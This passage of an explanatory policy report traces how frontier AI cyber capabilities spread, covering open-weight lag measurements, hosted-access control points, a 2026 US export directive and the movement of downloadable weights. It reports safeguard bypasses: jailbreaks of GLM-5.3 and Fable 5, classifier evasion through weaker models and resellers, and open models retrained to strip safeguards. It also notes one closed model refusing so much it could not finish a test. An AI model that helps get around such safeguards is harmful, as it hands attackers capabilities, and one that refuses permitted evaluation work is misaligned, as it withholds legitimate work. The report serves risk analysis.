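The results are also uncertain. The institutes combine a model's results into one cyber score using an approach based on item response theory, which estimates task difficulty and model ability together. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. Most models' scores rest on many kinds of cyber task, but Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the testers could run. They had to estimate Kimi K3's score from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider.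 The zero at the last stage also doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the 41 flaws were a random sample, a model that succeeds 7% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing on all of them.

### How analysts measure the lag

Capability lag is the time between the first model to show a capability and the first model of another kind, here open-weight, to match it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts this as a formula. If an open-weight model comes out on date *D* with a score of *S*, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*, then

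lag = *D* − *T*.

Epoch's scores provide an example. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. GPT-5 had fallen just short of that score in August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro exceeded it on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. The lag from Gemini 3 Pro to Kimi K2.6 is therefore about five months. This estimate is uncertain because Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

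Epoch's own, more elaborate calculation covers every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark data, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag between the two dates was four months. It was six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher.

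AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, of which 18 suit a technically minded non-expert and 8 need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's headline figure of a 4 to 7 month lag comes from these results.

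The headline leaves out V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag on this test must be at least seven months, and is probably longer. But AISI considers simulated networks like this one weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them.

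Several figures from other researchers appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. The newest cyber figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

| Measured by | Skill | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | The best available, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
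| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General, on another index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | Open models as a group | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Open models as a group | 7 months |
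| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber, on Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why one lag can't stand in for another

AISI's 4 to 7 months and Epoch's 4 months measure different things at different times. AISI measured each open-weight model's lag on its release date, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Epoch averaged over all those days, which makes its figure longer, but it also counted a near match as catching up, which makes it shorter. Nobody has worked out what AISI's method would give for general capability.

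The two series have moved in opposite directions. By AISI's measure, the cyber lag has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months found in its earlier, internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's figure for general capability has grown from three months to four.

A single model can lag by different amounts in general and cyber ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Its lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in cyber. An analyst who used the general lag to forecast cyber ability would have expected that ability two months too late. Such a forecast could also be too early, since Barry's cyber lag for GLM-5.3 is longer than Epoch's general lag.

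Benchmarks also introduce error. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The true general lag may therefore be longer than four months, since Epoch's index relies on public results. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

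None of these lags is a forecast. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. SC Media reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 appeared after four months, but whether it matches Mythos depends on the measure. On Epoch's index it had not caught up, because Barry's figure suggests a lag of six to seven months, and counting back that far from August leads to January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Fasano and colleagues put the two models in the same class because GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits by itself. Either way, it is capable enough to worry about. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that it produced working attacks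 on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### A check on one test

Even on one test, the lag depends on whether a later model has to complete it once or as often as the first model did. Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in July, in 1 of 10.

The lag was about three months if the capability means completing the network at all. It was more than three months and still growing if the capability means completing the network as often as Mythos Preview did, because Kimi K3 had not matched that rate in July. The best closed models had meanwhile reached 6 and 7 out of 10.

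Ten attempts are also very few. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 10%, it would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of ten), and the institutes would then have recorded no match. If its true rate were 30%, the rate observed for Mythos Preview, it would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. The results can't rule out that the two models were equally good at this task, or that Kimi K3 was far worse and got lucky.

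Which definition to use depends on the attacker. A criminal group that doesn't care which hospital it hits can keep trying elsewhere, so analysts should use the date of the first success. AISI estimates that a full run on the network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If Kimi K3 cost as much as Opus, ten runs would cost $850, well below the $10,000 limit in the invented country's hospital test. A spy who wants to get into one well-watched ministry can't fail nine times first, because the failures would set off alarms. In that case, analysts should wait for a high success rate, preferably on a network with defenders.

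### Equal skill, unequal safeguards

SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risks, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused nothing, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it could not finish the cyber test. The test therefore couldn't show which model was more capable at hacking, but it did show what an ordinary user with bad intentions would get from each, which is closer to what a government needs to know.

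CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped with building exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models did. But it appeared harder to trick into dropping its safeguards than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI adds that this resistance matters little once people run the model themselves.

Z.ai's two-week delay doesn't seem to have changed much for GLM-5.3. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

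Analysts should therefore date a capability separately for each release route. Selected partners had a model that could complete The Last Ones in early April 2026, when Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview. The public got one on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 as a hosted service with safeguards. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of another, Kimi K3, at the end of July.

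## How do hosted models reach users in a jurisdiction?

On the invented country's map, the hosted service was the only path that might already be open, and it is also the path that involves the most companies. Each resident's request goes to a machine run by a company, and the answer comes back the same way, so in principle someone can inspect every request and refuse it.

### One request, there and back

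Suppose a nurse at the hospital in the invented country asks a scheduling assistant to rearrange next week's shifts. A local software firm sells the assistant but has no model of its own. The firm's server adds instructions to the nurse's request and sends both to a cloud company abroad, which runs a US developer's model under licence.

When the software firm opened its account, the cloud company or a specialist identity checker compared the firm's name, address and payment card with other records. Now the cloud company only confirms that the request carries the firm's key, a long password that identifies the account to charge.

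The request then reaches the classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous content in requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. When the classifiers stop a request to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, an older model answers instead and the user gets a notice. If they let the nurse's request through, the model writes an answer, which the classifiers also check, and the new shifts travel back through the cloud company and the software firm to the hospital. The provider may also store the exchange and search it later for patterns of misuse. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days for this purpose.

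| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Local internet provider | That the hospital contacts the software firm (encryption normally hides the content) | The connection |
| Software firm | The nurse's account and words | The nurse's account |
| Payment or identity checker | The firm's details, but no requests | A payment, or the opening of an account |
| Cloud company | The firm's account, how much it uses and, depending on the contract, the text | The firm's account |
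| Developer | The text, if the contract allows it, and usually the firm's name but not the nurse's | A type of request, or the whole model |
| Developer's home government | What the companies report to it | The service, by ordering the companies to act |

Only the internet provider and the software firm are in the country, and neither controls the model. The developer does, but its customer is the software firm, so it may see all of the firm's users as a single account, even if one is a thief and the other thousand are nurses.

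### Direct, resold, embedded and unauthorised access

A developer knows most about the people who buy from it directly. It has their payment details and can close one person's account without affecting anybody else.

When a model is sold through a cloud marketplace, such as Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, the cloud company has its own contract with the customer. It may run the model in a local data centre, and governments sometimes wrongly assume that this gives them control. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, points out that Australia's GovAI platform, which serves government agencies, runs on AWS and Microsoft's cloud, and that AWS will also operate the country's Top Secret cloud. The developer, the cloud company and the US government could each restrict what Australians can use, even on machines in Australia. Merchant thinks that contracts and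 Australian law would give Australia some means of resisting such restrictions, but wouldn't guarantee success.

Models embedded in other products are harder to find, and a company may be using a frontier model that nobody there chose. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to businesses, recommends looking for embedded models in sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, and warns about software that automatically switches to the newest model.

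Users can also be wrong about whose model they are using. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that in one ten-day period Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. This is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot.

Some intermediaries sell access to models without the developer's permission. In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of a Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, a second-hand account of that reporting, adds that some resellers set up companies abroad to sign business contracts.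 It also repeats an unsourced figure of tens of thousands of resellers nationwide.

The customers it mentions are scholars and engineers who like using Claude to write code, so much of this demand is probably harmless. Analysts should still give unauthorised resellers their own node, because neither the developer nor any government is likely to know who buys from them.

### Access for selected partners

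Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, but each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries.

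ORF Middle East (2026) reports that the White House blocked an earlier plan to expand this list from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and the supply of computing power.

OpenAI put stricter automated safeguards on GPT-5.5, its public model, and offered more advanced cyber abilities to defenders it had vetted, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It also released a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on a limited basis. Chatham House reports that OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access.

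Both schemes keep the strongest tools from criminals, but also from most of the people criminals attack. Suppose the invented hospital runs a common operating system and booking software written by a local firm. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in the operating system, the hospital gets the fix in its next update without using the model itself. Nobody in the programme examines the booking software, so its flaws remain until someone else finds them.

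Until another developer releases a similar model, defenders with access can look for flaws in their own systems. Those without access are safer for a few months, but their systems will be no better protected when attackers get the new model.

Authorities outside the United States responded in different ways. Germany's central bank called for European access to Mythos, while FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, warned that making such models broadly available without controls would be a "systemic risk". India's finance minister held an emergency meeting on 23 April and told banks to coordinate their response to threats. In Singapore, the monetary authority called in the heads of the major banks, and a minister told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and might not get early access to future models either.

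The EU gained access slowly. The first Glasswing group included no EU bodies, and Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* reported concern that the bloc would be left exposed. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides spent months arguing about the type and scope of access, although Techzine's headline, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, presented it as already granted. New US restrictions also complicated the talks.

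Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and according to an unnamed source, neither did the UK's institute. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

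By then, Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 should have been over for about two weeks. If Fasano and colleagues are right about that model's capabilities, anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos Preview before ENISA, the EU's own agency, had access to Mythos. An analyst who marked ENISA's link as open when Anthropic made its offer would have been wrong for more than three months.

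### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers tried to break Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

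CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Americans could have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the directive arrived. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept running.

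The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the directive kept from foreigners capabilities that a Chinese model already offered them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the directive gave no details of the government's concern to compare with Anthropic's account.

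The motive was also unclear. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, couldn't tell whether the administration was targeting Anthropic in particular or being extremely cautious about national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive resisted. Other countries' access may therefore depend on a dispute between the US government and the company.

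On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Bove counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions only government organisations. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft waited longer, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos 5 remained unsettled.

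Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised US agencies early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the United States still has no set process for approving frontier models, so no one knows what would trigger the next directive.

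Another government can therefore close this route within hours, and service can resume within a day once that government relents, though in this case the negotiation in between took 18 days. Analysts should record the developer's home government as a control point on every hosted link, including links through a local data centre. They should also ask what would stop working if access were cut. If the invented hospital's security scanner depended on Fable 5, it could have failed that Friday night, and the staff might not have known that it contained a US model.

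### How well monitoring and customer checks work

To assess this route, analysts need to know how often providers miss dangerous users, but providers don't publish that. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. These bans cover every kind of rule-breaking, including use from countries where Anthropic does not sell, and one operator can hold thousands of accounts. The requests that Moonshot allegedly passed on came through 5,380 accounts. Users appealed against 398,000 bans and won about one appeal in ten, so the checks also shut out some legitimate customers.

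Anthropic's misuse report is more useful here because it describes five biological cases in some detail. Anthropic withholds the names of institutions, countries and biological agents in the most sensitive passages, so outsiders can't verify much of the report. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya at a military institute, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. They closed the platform's accounts, but its operator regained access within days. The platform also reached Claude through a service that stores no conversations. Some business customers want this for privacy, but it leaves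 investigators with little to search.

The safeguards worked better against a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu viruses that adapt to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help.

In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the work, although the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen one. They also allowed most of the work in the last two cases, on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from obtaining known biological weapons, but these users were trained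 scientists working on new molecules.

Anthropic concludes that a filter can't detect why a scientist wants an answer, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has verified. Verifying users seems workable for laboratories, which are fairly few and have a government or university to vouch for them, but it would be much harder for a general model with hundreds of millions of users.

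For most users, Anthropic's identity checks begin only after its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, so these checks can't catch abuse that the systems miss.

A check can also correctly approve a customer without stopping the wrong person from using the service. One criminal operation stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russia-based group that built software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

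### Blocking by country

Many access rules exclude whole countries to avoid having to assess individual users. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) argues that this approach has already failed for spyware. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which they restrict exports of arms and of technologies with military uses. Some states never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so spyware companies set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest. The Israeli firm QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European buyers.

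Companies can buy AI services through subsidiaries in other countries. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but US export rules on AI don't cover their subsidiaries, so the sales were legal. The Atlantic Council wants resellers and business customers to disclose who ultimately owns them, and wants governments to track key people as well as company names.

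The comparison with spyware is helpful but incomplete. Spyware firms moved because they wanted to keep selling, while in many of the AI cases the buyer hides from a developer that wants to refuse the sale. A developer that hosts its model handles every request, so it can cut off a customer at any time. The Atlantic Council gives examples of country rules failing but doesn't estimate how often they fail.

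These rules can restrict users by location, nationality or ownership, which often don't match. A Chinese engineer in Toronto would pass a location test but fail the nationality test in the June directive. A Tencent subsidiary in Singapore would also pass a location test but fail an ownership test. Developers also differ in which locations they restrict. Google permits the use of its services in Hong Kong, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it.

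Country blocks would do little to protect the invented country. If the government persuaded a developer to stop serving its territory, the country's hospital would lose the model immediately, while a criminal group abroad could keep its account. Blocking the group's home country might help, but the government doesn't know which country that is.

A developer's block also covers only its own models. The platform in the chikungunya case had already been using another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

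## How do downloadable models reach a jurisdiction and spread within it?

Kimi K3 was a hosted model for its first eleven days, starting on 16 July 2026. During that time Moonshot could close any customer's account or switch off the whole service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. On 27 July it published the weights and gave up that control.

### How Moonshot released Kimi K3

Moonshot AI promised in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the model's full weights by 27 July. It was already working with inference providers and open-source software maintainers to make the model run properly on other people's machines. When Tinycore Studios (2026) reported the launch, Moonshot had not yet posted any files or confirmed a licence. Hugging Face's countdown page, *Upcoming release* (2026), offered an email as soon as the weights were public, and 230 people were waiting with less than two days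 to go.

Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights on Hugging Face on 27 July, as scheduled (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Willison (2026) linked to the files that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The Decoder reports that Moonshot also released a technical report and some of its infrastructure software, which could help other companies build similar models.

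Evaluators therefore had eleven days to test K3 between the launch of the service and the release of the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment after seven days, based on a limited set of tests. AISI planned to give K3 the same tests as other open-weight models once the weights were public, but by then nobody could withdraw the model in response to the results.

Casper and colleagues see staged release as a way for a developer to watch for unexpected uses, and to change its safeguards or plans, before it gives up control. Moonshot's service was a poor trial because the company could observe only some of the people who wanted to try the model. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run short of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

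A government that read the assessment on 23 July had four days to warn its hospitals before the files appeared, but the hospitals could not have fixed many of their systems in that time. It is unclear whether K3 would pass the invented country's hospital test. A model that did pass could follow the same route on the same timetable.

### From one upload to many copies

The upload is the best-documented step. A hub's public page shows which account posted the files, when, and under what licence. It usually includes a model card, which is the developer's description of the model. Moonshot AI's K3 model soon appeared in other places too. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, is in a catalogue for companies that buy Dell servers, and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, has a version that another group converted for Huawei's Ascend chips.

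Users upload their own copies of models. One Hugging Face account holds a full copy of an earlier Moonshot model, and the copy's history begins with an entry titled *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, so anyone can see where it came from. A person who instead downloads the files and uploads them under a new name can leave out the origin.

Most of the models people publish after that are altered versions. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but may lose some accuracy. Further training changes the weights to suit a particular task. Most of these altered models are harmless, but Casper and colleagues report that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

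Other people convert the files for programs that run models on ordinary computers. Inference providers also load the files and run the model for customers, who never handle the weights. TechInformed reports that K3's licence requires certain hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. These agreements give Moonshot a list of the larger providers that comply with the licence. The requirement doesn't cover internal use, so a group that runs K3 only for itself would not appear on the list even if it complied too.

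| Step | What record exists | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to a hub | A public page with the account, date, files and licence | Copies that the developer gave out privately |
| Download | The hub's own log and a public total | What the person does with the file next |
| Copy on another hub | A new public page, with the origin if the uploader gives it | Renamed copies and copies on private drives |
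| Compression or further training | A tag naming the original model, if the uploader adds one | Altered models that nobody publishes |
| Conversion for local software | A public page for the converted file, if its maker shares it | Conversions on a user's own machine |
| Resale by an inference provider | The provider's records of accounts, payments and perhaps requests | Almost everything, for anyone outside the company |
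| Use on a private machine | Whatever the owner chooses to log | Almost everything, for anyone else |

Suppose a student in the invented country downloads K3 to a university server and copies it to disks for two friends. The hub would count one download, though the country would now have three copies. The university's network log would also record the download, which would take about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. That log may be the last record of the model's movement that anyone other than the three students could check.

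### What researchers have measured on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models publicly available on Hugging Face at the time. A model's metadata can include a tag that names its parent, the model its maker started from. They used these tags to link models to their parents and draw family trees.

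The family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 147 models over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's original, five by further training and 13 by compression. The rest of the tree descends from just two of the five further-trained models. If the hub deleted IBM's original, the compressed and retrained models would still work. Adapters, which are small add-on files, would work for anyone who had kept a copy of the model they modify.

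Further down a model family tree, model cards become shorter and rely more on templates, and some derivatives carry looser licences than their parents allow. A third of all models have no card. Uploaders supply the tag that names a model's parent, so a derivative without one looks like an unrelated new model. Laufer and colleagues compared models by the text of their metadata and cards, but two models with similar descriptions may behave very differently. An analyst can use a tree to find the descendants of a hazardous model, but has to test each one to learn whether it still has the hazardous capability.

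The best data on who supplies the models that people download come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and the paper uses the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 models account for 97.6% of all downloads.

Longpre and colleagues also had to remove many automatic downloads. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run automated tests, although hardly anyone uses that model. The researchers therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This excludes most automatic downloads, but also any genuine downloads of older models.

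Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and those from US developers had 15.8%. Over the whole period, Chinese developers had 6.3% and US developers 27.5%. Most of the rest went to models from people without a known affiliation and from international online groups. The most downloaded account in that last year, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for the desktop application LM Studio. DeepSeek was the most downloaded original developer, with 9.6%. An analyst who watched only DeepSeek's own page would therefore have missed many copies of its models.

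Neither study follows a model after it leaves the hub. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) follows models one step further. It covers models with security flaws, such as files that can run an attacker's code on the machine that loads them. These flaws endanger the model's users and are unrelated to hazardous capabilities, but the paper's search method would also work for a hazardous model.

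Researchers took 16,977 flagged models from a security company's database and searched public code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, for each model's exact name. They also found derivatives through parent tags, which identify the model a derivative was built from, and looked for the models in Spaces, the small applications that Hugging Face hosts. Of the 16,977 models, 3,757 (22.1%) were each named in at least one public project. The names appeared in more than 21,000 places across over 5,000 projects. The models also had 419 further-trained derivatives and ran in more than 1,200 applications.

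One flagged model, which classifies the mood of a text, had 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 projects and 82 applications, and 24 other models descended from it. People kept using the model even though the hub had published a warning about it. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the code they analysed that programmers checked where a model had come from.

A search by exact name misses renamed copies and private code, so the true spread must be wider than the results show. It would also miss the criminal group in the invented country, which has no reason to publish its work. The method is better suited to finding which local companies and public bodies have built a particular model into their products. The government could search for K3 this way within a few days, and a hospital supplier that used it might appear in the results.

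### Why downloads don't count or locate users

Longpre and colleagues count at most one download of a model per user per day, which prevents a faulty script from adding thousands. The number of downloads can still differ greatly from the number of people using a model. A test server that fetches a model every night can add 365 downloads a year even if nobody uses the model. An inference provider may download a model once and serve 100,000 customers from that copy.

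Hugging Face's figures don't include copies from ModelScope, a company's internal store or a friend's disk. They may also include five downloads by one person who is testing which compressed version of a model runs best.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* groups downloads by the country of the model's developer. China's 17.1% is therefore the share of downloads that were of Chinese models, wherever the people downloading them were. A government can't use this data to find out how many of its residents have downloaded K3. Hugging Face could presumably estimate that from the IP addresses in its logs, but a resident who downloads to a rented server abroad would be counted in the server's country.

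Popularity is also a poor guide to hazard. In the snapshot by Laufer and colleagues, the most downloaded model on the site detects explicit images. Download counts are more useful for narrower comparisons, such as whether interest in a new model is growing faster than it did for the previous one. For the invented country, "unknown, at least one" is a sensible entry in the "users" field, since a single capable group is enough to pose a hazard.

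Only inference providers could supply a direct measure of use. Longpre and colleagues rejected data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers and publishes rankings, because it has a limited range of models and users. They consider filtered Hugging Face downloads the most reliable measure available. They may be right, but these downloads measure a developer's popularity.

### Holding the weights and being able to run them

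K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At 4 bits each, and with 8 bits to a byte, they need

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes (TB). The files are slightly larger, at 1.56 TB. Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs, explains that Moonshot stored some parts of the model more precisely, so the average is about 4.5 bits.

A disk that holds 1.56 TB is cheap, but the model has to be in the fast memory of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) to answer at a useful speed. K3 consists mainly of 896 sub-networks called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token. Each token's calculation therefore uses only about 104 billion parameters, but the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

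| Hardware | Total accelerator memory | Can it load K3? |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with eight Nvidia H100s | 640 GB | No |
| One machine with eight Nvidia B200s | 1,536 GB | No, by a narrow margin |
| Two machines with eight Nvidia H200s each | 2,256 GB | Yes |
| One machine with eight Nvidia B300s | More than 2,000 GB | Yes |

Runpod reports the results for the H100, B200 and B300. The H200 result comes from a user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, in which the weights took up about 103 GB on each chip and left 38 GB for running the model. Based on memory alone, a group using H100s would need at least 20. vLLM's *Kimi K3* setup guide gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300s or eight AMD MI355Xs, and recommends several machines for a service with many customers.

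This changes one link on the invented country's map. In their record for the domestic GPU cloud, the analysts assumed one server with eight GPUs at about $12,000 a month. If the cloud company has H200s, K3 needs two servers, at $24,000 a month or about $800 a day. A criminal group with a few hundred thousand dollars could afford that. But if the company has only one machine with eight H100s, the link is closed for K3, even though every resident can download the files. The analysts should therefore ask the two cloud companies which chips they have and how many one customer can rent at once.

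The software is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. vLLM's guide is dated 27 July, the day the weights came out, so a competent administrator had instructions from the start. User reports also shorten the work for the next person. The H200 user, for example, reported that one of the two programs they tried ran out of memory while loading the model, and published the settings that worked for the other.

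Small models have no such hardware requirement. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 3.5 GB, about 1/450 the size of K3, and fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how the programmer Georgi Gerganov made this practical in March 2023 with llama.cpp, a free program that runs models without a special chip. A computer has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token, and on a home machine this often takes longer than the arithmetic, so compressing the weights also speeds up the answers.

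Anyone who can install a desktop application can now run a downloadable model without an account, and without an internet connection once it is downloaded. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models of February 2026, which include small models with compressed versions and instructions for local use.

A laptop model is much less capable than K3, and there is no evidence that one could pass the hospital test today. Analysts should still record two dates for each capability. The first is when any open-weight model shows it, because people who can rent or buy a server can then get it. The second is when a model that fits on an ordinary computer shows it, because customer checks at GPU clouds would then no longer stop anybody from using it.

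### Where the hardware is

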